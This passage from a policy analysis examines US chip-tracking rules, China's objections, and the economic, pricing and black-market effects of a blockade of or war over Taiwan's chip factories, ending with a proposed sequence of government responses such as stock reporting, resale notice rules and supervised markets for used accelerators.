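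Privacy is a problem for honest owners outside China too. A central record of the world's most advanced AI chips would be useful to spies and thieves, and it would show competitors how much computing power a company has. The government could limit the damage by having accredited auditors keep the exact addresses and storing only whether each chip passed its location check. Under the June amendment, the department must make allowances for countries whose laws protect personal data or require companies to store data locally.

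The Chinese government has also objected on economic grounds. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington condemned the Chip Security Act and two related bills, warning against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A simple timing check would disrupt trade far less than a ban on sales. But Beijing was already holding back licensed H200s, partly because of security concerns, and compulsory tracking could give it another reason. Some Chinese buyers might then prefer smuggled chips made before the rule took effect.

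## What a sudden loss of Taiwan's output would do

TSMC's factories in Taiwan have kept running through every chip shortage since 2020. A blockade or war could stop them or cut them off from their customers. Neither has happened, so any account of the consequences is a scenario based on economic estimates and smaller shortages. Bloomberg Economics (2026) considers both a full blockade and a war unlikely for now but expects the risk of conflict to keep rising.

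### How much comes from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip output depend on how "advanced" is defined. Bloomberg Economics calculates from 2024 capacity data that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips (processors rather than memory) and 31% of less advanced chips. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* puts the island's share of high-end chips at 90%.

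AI accelerators depend on Taiwan even more heavily. TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, mostly on the island, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The main exception is Huawei, whose separate supply chain produced about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC also controls essentially all CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Losing Taiwan could therefore remove 90% or more of new accelerators, rather than 60%.

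Factories elsewhere could replace little of this quickly. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's first Arizona plant, which makes 4-nanometre chips, was increasing production in July. The company expects to start production at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027 and at a 3-nanometre plant in Japan in 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its third-quarter earnings call. It plans 13 more advanced plants in Taiwan over the next few years but only five or six abroad. In early 2026, AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that a designer needs years to get a chip working on another company's production process.

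Chip inventories would not last long. TSMC had 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, but that presumably includes many unfinished wafers, most of them in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. According to Mickle, however, McKinsey found in a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months. Both estimates may be right, because smaller firms usually hold less stock.

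The accelerators already in data centres would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now about 50 million H100-equivalents.

### Blockade or destruction

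The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a minor conflict lasting several weeks, in which Chinese forces try to "quarantine" Taiwan's main ports and American warships escort merchant ships through. Six weeks without exports would hold back about 12% of a year's output, though much of it would be delayed rather than lost if the factories kept running. Finished chips are light enough to fly out, so closing the ports alone might do more harm by keeping out fuel and materials than by stopping chip exports.

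Taiwan depends on imported energy. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an interruption to this supply could devastate the world economy, but Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). A power failure could turn a short blockade into a long shortage. Bloomberg Economics thinks that idled factories might need months to resume exports.

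A long blockade would stop both exports and essential imports, but the factories could restart after it ended. Traders would not know when that would be. Someone who paid three times the usual price for chips would lose heavily if the blockade ended a month later, so hoarding would be riskier than after a disaster that had clearly destroyed the factories.

In a war, missiles, cyberattacks or power cuts could shut down the factories, and engineers might refuse to work. Taiwan might also disable the factories itself. Yadav and Reason argue that a threat to demolish them would not be very credible, and that sabotaging key equipment is a more plausible last resort. They think an evacuation of essential staff is unlikely, partly because the right people would be hard to identify. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would struggle to win the engineers' cooperation,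 so the main effect would be that everyone lost Taiwan's output.

*What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) discusses an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that China plans for a quick win. Even a short war could cause a shortage lasting years. A new factory takes two to three years to build in normal times, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Yadav and Reason say that TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines. Replacing them would probably take ASML years, even if it supplied no one else.

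### Estimates of the economic damage

Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long blockade and a year-long war between the United States and China, though it expects that either would probably end sooner. The McKinsey report covers the loss of Taiwan's chips. Fortune (2023) cites an older estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group for a blockade alone.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | United States | China |
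|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | One-year blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics | One-year US–China war | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | −6.6% | −11% |
| McKinsey, in Mickle | Taiwan's factories stop | Not given | −11% ($2.5 trillion) | −16% ($2.8 trillion) |
| Rhodium Group, in Fortune | Blockade | $2 trillion | Not given | Not given |

Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries using chips cut output in line with their chip supply. In its blockade scenario, production falls by 60% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30% for products with older chips, such as cars. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older chips. Production outside China then falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other products that use chips.

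This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers would put scarce chips in their most profitable products, so the value of their output might fall less than the quantity. But one missing part can stop a whole factory, as carmakers found when Nexperia's diodes ran out. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost more than 15% of world output if every industry that depends on chips stopped.

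War games offer some evidence about how people would react. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build very powerful AI. Taiwan often came up but did not determine the outcome. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. Players tried to accumulate computing power, and espionage was common. These lessons come from three people who ran the games. The designers presumably decided how much a chip shortage would slow research, so the games are better evidence about hoarding and espionage than about how much AI progress depends on new chips.

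### Prices after a 60% fall in supply

A 60% fall leaves buyers with 40% of the usual quantity of new chips. In the simple price model, with a constant elasticity of demand, the price changes as follows:

elasticity of 1: new price ÷ old price = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5

elasticity of 0.5: new price ÷ old price = (1 ÷ 0.4)² = 6.25

A $30,000 accelerator would then cost $75,000 or about $188,000.

Both figures assume that buyers want as many chips as before at the old price. A deep recession would make this untrue. Consumers would buy fewer phones and cars, and AI companies that depend on investors might be unable to raise money. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis could cause a market crash and a slump in investment. The price rise would then be smaller:

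| Fall in demand at the old price | Price multiple, elasticity of 1 | Price multiple, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A recession would reduce demand for some chips more than others. Armed forces would probably want more chips in a war, and their suppliers could outbid a struggling phone maker. The average price might therefore rise only moderately while the price of a particular military part rose enormously.

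The model doesn't work for accelerators. If new supply fell by 90%, it predicts that the price would rise 10-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 100-fold at 0.5. But hardly anyone would pay $3 million for a $30,000 chip when millions of similar ones were already running. Most buyers would try to buy or rent those instead.

Rents would rise more gradually. Suppose no new chips arrived for a year, while demand for computing power at today's rents grew 2.5-fold, in line with recent growth in supply. Existing machines would meet all of that demand at first but only 40% of it by the end of the year, when rents would have risen 2.5-fold or 6.25-fold, the same multiples as before. Governments might therefore have several months before the black market in accelerators reached its full size, although hoarding would start sooner because buyers could see the shortage coming.

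### Where illicit chips would come from

Used accelerators would be the largest source of black-market chips. If 2% of today's 50 million H100-equivalents changed hands illegally, that would be a million, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling into China through 2025. Many of the sellers would never have smuggled anything before. A cloud company that went bankrupt in the recession might auction its servers, and a front company could outbid the honest buyers. Most used accelerators would still be useful, because they last several years, according to Epoch AI, and most of the 50 million H100-equivalents are less than two years old.

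Theft would become more tempting too. At $188,000 per accelerator, the chips in a standard eight-chip server would be worth $1.5 million, compared with $240,000 today. Large data centres have guards and cameras, but their technicians routinely remove broken parts, and a dishonest technician could steal a working accelerator by reporting it as faulty. Lorries, repair shops and small university clusters would be easier targets.

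Companies would also have chips they could not use. A carmaker that had run out of one Taiwanese processor might still have a warehouse full of other chips, and would need cash while its factory stood idle. Selling these chips would usually be legal and useful, but the buyer might export them illegally or mix them with counterfeits.

Companies that resold their allocated chips would add a few new ones to the black market. A company that received an accelerator at list price could resell it for a profit of $158,000, which would tempt even honest companies.

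Computing power can also change hands without any chip moving. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Anthropic uses SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. In a shortage, a tenant with a long contract at the old price could sublet its machines at a large profit. A banned customer could rent through a front company, and criminals could use stolen cloud accounts. A laboratory without enough chips might also steal a finished AI model to save the computing power needed to train one, as players often did in the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran.

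### Why controls on new exports would miss much of it

Export licences are most useful when most computing power is in new chips. At the recent growth rate, companies would sell about 75 million H100-equivalents over the next year, on top of the existing 50 million, so new chips would make up 60% of the world's computing power by the end of it (75 ÷ 125). If the loss of Taiwan's output cut those sales by 90%, to 7.5 million, even perfect checks on new sales would cover only about 13% of the total (7.5 ÷ 57.5).

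US law would still forbid someone in Malaysia to send an old server to China without a licence. But the manufacturer would have no part in the resale, so it could not refuse the order or check the buyer. It could threaten to stop supplying the owner, but this would do little to deter an owner that expected no new chips for years. Location checks would help only where governments had introduced them before the crisis.

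Investigators would also have to watch resales within the United States. Epoch AI found that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. An American company can normally sell a used server to another American company without an export licence, so smugglers could buy from bankrupt firms in Texas as well as from distributors in Singapore. The first sale might be legal, and the illegal export might follow months later.

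### Who would buy

AI companies would want accelerators most, and those in China would have particular reasons to buy them illegally. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or computing power abroad, according to Epoch AI figures in *Weekly* (2026), a chip-industry newsletter. A war would probably end their access to rented American chips in other countries. If Huawei's suppliers kept producing, Huawei could too, and China would lose less of its new supply than the United States would. China might still want more Nvidia chips than before.

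Smugglers could also take some chips out of China. If China stopped exporting older chips during a war, carmakers and arms manufacturers elsewhere would look for them in Turkey or the Gulf. A trader who smuggled diodes out of Shenzhen would be breaking Chinese law.

Armed forces would be among the least price-sensitive buyers. F-35 fighters contain TSMC components, according to Fortune. An air force would pay a very high price for a small part that kept its aircraft flying. It might need only a few hundred, too few to justify a production run at another factory but enough to attract a broker. The Pentagon's rules against counterfeits would make such purchases slower and more expensive, and contractors would press for exemptions.

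Governments might well tolerate illicit purchases by their own suppliers. Chinese officials already seem to ignore the dealers who sell banned Nvidia chips. Western governments would probably find it easiest to ignore purchases that broke only an enemy's law, such as buying diodes smuggled out of China. They would find it harder to excuse a contractor that bought chips stolen from an ally's hospital. Still, an official who found stolen chips in a missile factory might decide that keeping the factory running was more important than prosecuting the contractor.

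Such tolerance would make theft more profitable, because thieves would learn that arms makers bought chips without asking where they came from. A government could instead let contractors declare chips of doubtful origin, then test the chips at a public laboratory and compensate the rightful owner. No government is known to have tried this with chips, and it could encourage theft unless contractors also had to name the seller.

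### An order of response

Governments would first need to find out which chips were left, and where, so that they could allocate them. The table gives a possible sequence. "Conjecture" marks a step with no known example in a chip shortage.

| When | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Make chipmakers, distributors and cloud companies report their stocks | Partly tried: the US asked for voluntary replies in 2021 |
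| First week | Give priority to a short list of essential uses | Tried for defence electronics, but not for the whole chip market |
| First week | Refuse cancellable orders | Tried by suppliers in the memory shortage |
| First week | Require notice before anyone moves many used accelerators | Conjecture |
| First three months | Reserve computing time for essential users | Renting is routine; rationing it by government order is conjecture |
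| First three months | Open a supervised market for used chips | Conjecture |
| First three months | Warn banks that handle payments for smugglers | Tried in the Russian trade, with some success |
| First three months | Inspect data centres at home as well as abroad | Tried abroad; routine checks at home are conjecture |
| Following years | Build factories and packaging plants outside Taiwan | Under way, but slow |
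| Following years | Approve alternative suppliers | Tried by carmakers; can take a year or more |
| Following years | Rebuild stocks once chips are plentiful | Tried by companies; a proposed US tax credit is untested |

The notice rule would be the most urgent of the new steps, because owners could start selling on the first day of a shortage. It might cover anyone who sold or moved more than 100 accelerators within a month, counting companies with the same owner as one. The rule would delay some honest sales, so officials would need to reply within a few days. It would do little to prevent theft, but it would help investigators trace a missing server.

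During the next three months, the government could limit resale by reserving computing time for users instead of handing out accelerators. A hospital that received 10,000 hours on a cloud company's machines would have no chip to resell, and the company could stop the service if somebody else used the hours. The government would have to compensate the customers it displaced. Reserving time would work only for computing, since a car or a missile needs the chip itself.

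A supervised market could give honest owners a better way to sell chips than through unknown brokers. Buyers and sellers would prove their identity, and the operator would test the chips and record their serial numbers. Prices would have to be free to rise, or sellers would go back to the brokers. Foreign buyers under sanctions would still look elsewhere, but fewer chips might reach the dealers who supply them.

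New factories would do the most to end the shortage, and the United States has been trying to attract them for years. TSMC has raised its planned investment there to $265 billion, with at least four more plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Yet Mickle reports that the United States would still have only about 10% of the world's chip production in 2030, because other countries are building too. American-made chips cost over 25% more, and for years the largest buyers were reluctant to order them. According to Stratechery, companies probably won't pay to insure themselves against a war that may never come, and are more likely to support a second supplier because TSMC cannot meet their ordinary demand.

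The public case for paying more is stronger. Suppose the United States paid 25% more for $100 billion of chips a year. The extra $25 billion would be 1% of the $2.5 trillion that McKinsey estimated the country would lose without Taiwan's chips. If the new plants prevented the whole loss, the extra cost would be worthwhile at any annual risk of losing Taiwan's output above 1%. If they prevented only a fifth of it, which is probably more realistic, the risk would have to exceed 5%.

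Larger stocks would help sooner than factories, but only if companies accumulated the chips before the crisis. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, has proposed that the Pentagon buy several years' supply of chips for critical weapons in advance, and that manufacturers receive a 25% tax credit on stocks above 45 days' use. A manufacturer that uses $100 million of chips a year and keeps 90 days' supply would hold about $12 million of chips above the threshold and receive a credit of about $3 million. The government would need to suspend the credit on the first day of a blockade, because the credit would then reward hoarding.
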